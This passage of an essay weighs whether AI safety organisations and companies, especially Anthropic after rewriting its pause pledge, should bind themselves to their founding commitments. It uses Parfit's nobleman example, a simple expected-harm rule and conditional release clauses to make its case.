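One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum called this a textbook case of a competitive trap, in which each company does what its rivals' behaviour seems to require and everyone ends up worse off. Another participant thought even that was too generous, because nobody was forcing Anthropic to build more powerful models. A simpler objection is that Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A company is most tempted to break a pledge to pause when rivals are close behind it, and the new policy releases Anthropic from its pledge in that situation.

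The old pledge was less firm than many people assumed. Since October 2024, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and make a serious case to the US government for regulation. The rewrite broadened this existing exception. The board also only had to consult the trustees before changing the policy, so the pledge would last only as long as the people it restrained were willing to keep it.

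Anthropic has still held back a model since it rewrote its policy. In April 2026 it restricted access to Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems, and in June it released a similar model, Fable 5, with extra safeguards. Gadinis told NPR that the delay was easier because the founders and the trust agreed, and because Anthropic believed it was leading at the time. A delay under those conditions fits the new policy, but we can't infer from it what the company would do if it were behind.

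Around the time of its listing, Anthropic promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure. But thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow its development of new models unless the whole industry does. Investors and staff would be unwise to rely on the broader promise while Anthropic's formal documents allow it to do less.

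### The nobleman and his older self

Critics of these changes tend to assume that the founders were right the first time. An example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) helps to test that assumption. A young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit large estates in several years. He has socialist ideals and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that he will lose those ideals as he gets older. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as only his corrupted later self.

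In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to revoke the document. Normally the person who received a promise can release the one who made it, so she seems free to agree. But she may feel that she made the promise to the young man, and that the older one can't release her on his behalf. She may even feel that she has obligations to two different people.

The example makes binding look noble, partly because we probably share the young man's ideals. Suppose instead that he changes his mind because he learns that the peasants have no tools or seed, and that half of them would starve in the first winter. His wife should at least listen, because he may still have the same ideals and know more about farming. The young man treated every later change of mind as corruption, but if he had thought of this case, he would probably have wanted her to listen too.

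An AI safety organisation is especially likely to learn something its founders didn't know, since they often set it up to do so. The founders may also have chosen a bad strategy. If a group has bound itself to stopping all AI development and later finds that some new systems are the best defence against engineered viruses, it will have to campaign against something that could save many lives.

Founders can avoid part of the problem by binding the organisation to a question or an aim instead of a conclusion. A purpose such as "to find out whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and publish the results" allows any honest answer but still rules out selling training environments. This approach suits a research group better than a campaign.

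The nobleman's wife also has practical power, because he can't revoke the document without her consent. Anthropic's trustees are in a weaker position, since the founders can remove them with enough votes. But many of the people to whom an organisation made its early promises are usually still around, so a founder can ask donors and staff to release him. The nobleman can't ask his younger self, who no longer exists.

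### When is binding worthwhile?

Founders can compare two risks. Without a lock, later leaders may drift away from a good purpose. With one, they may have to stay with a purpose they have good reason to change. A simple rule is to bind the organisation if:

chance of bad drift × cost of that drift > chance of a justified change × cost of being stuck

Suppose the founders estimate a 20% chance of bad drift, which would do 10 units of harm, and a 10% chance that a change will be justified, in which case a lock that prevents it would do 15 units of harm. Any unit works if it is the same for both. The expected harm is 20% × 10 = 2 from drift and 10% × 15 = 1.5 from blocking a justified change, so on these numbers the founders should bind the organisation.

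A small change in the estimates can reverse the answer. If the chance of a justified change is 15%, the expected loss from being stuck is 2.25, and founders shouldn't bind the organisation. The break-even point is about 13%, and nobody can estimate such chances precisely enough to tell 10% from 15%. Founders should also be suspicious of their own estimates, because people usually find it easier to imagine their successors going wrong than to imagine being wrong themselves.

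The rule also depends on the lock working perfectly, and OpenAI's didn't. If a lock would stop only half of all bad drift but every justified change, its expected benefit falls to 1 while its expected harm stays at 1.5. This is a realistic danger, because leaders who want to escape their obligations will look for a way around the lock, while conscientious leaders will obey it even when it has become harmful.

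How tightly founders should bind an organisation therefore depends on what kind of organisation it is. A research group is likely to have good reason to change its purpose, so its founders should lock in its independence and its duty to publish but little else. A company that needs billions of dollars from investors faces constant pressure in one direction, which makes an unjustified change more likely and a strong lock more valuable. The founders of a campaign could set a closing date, since they can start another campaign if the danger is still there.

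### Commitments that name their own release

Founders can bind an organisation without doing so permanently, by making conditional commitments that state in advance what evidence would trigger an obligation or end it. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argues that companies can make good commitments despite disagreement about risk by tying safety measures to warning signs. People who disagree about whether a model will ever help someone build a biological weapon may still agree on what to do if a test shows that it can.

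The same device can release an organisation from a promise. A charity might promise to do no capabilities work unless three outside experts, at least one of whom is still worried about AI risk, agree that a stated body of evidence shows the danger has become small. The nobleman could have used a similar condition, telling his wife to revoke the document if the gift would cause a famine, but not merely because he had come to enjoy being rich.

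A release clause helps only if it lets through a larger share of justified changes than of bad drift. In the example above, a perfect unconditional lock has a net benefit of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Suppose a release clause lets through 60% of justified changes and a third of bad drift. The lock then prevents drift worth about 1.33 and blocks justified changes worth 0.6, so its net benefit rises to about 0.73. If the clause instead lets through 60% of both, the net benefit falls to 0.2, which is worse than having no clause.

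Who judges the evidence matters as much as how the commitment is worded. OpenAI's promise to help a rival had a fairly specific trigger, but OpenAI was the judge of whether it had been met. Anthropic will likewise decide for itself whether it has a significant lead. An independent evaluator would be more credible. Some conditions are very hard to write because there is no agreement on what evidence would show that a much more powerful future system is safe. Founders should admit this and set a date for reviewing the commitment instead of inventing a precise threshold.

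Some measures are costly and ineffective if only one company adopts them. AI Lab Watch suggests that a company should promise to adopt such measures if it is assured that all the other leading developers will too, and should explain what assurance it would accept. This would answer much of Anthropic's worry about pausing alone. It would also commit Anthropic to more than its present policy does, because a company that says only that it won't pause without a lead hasn't told its competitors what they could do to make it stop. A better pledge might say that Anthropic will pause training above a stated amount of computing power within 30 days of its main rivals doing the same, if inspectors can check every company's data centres.
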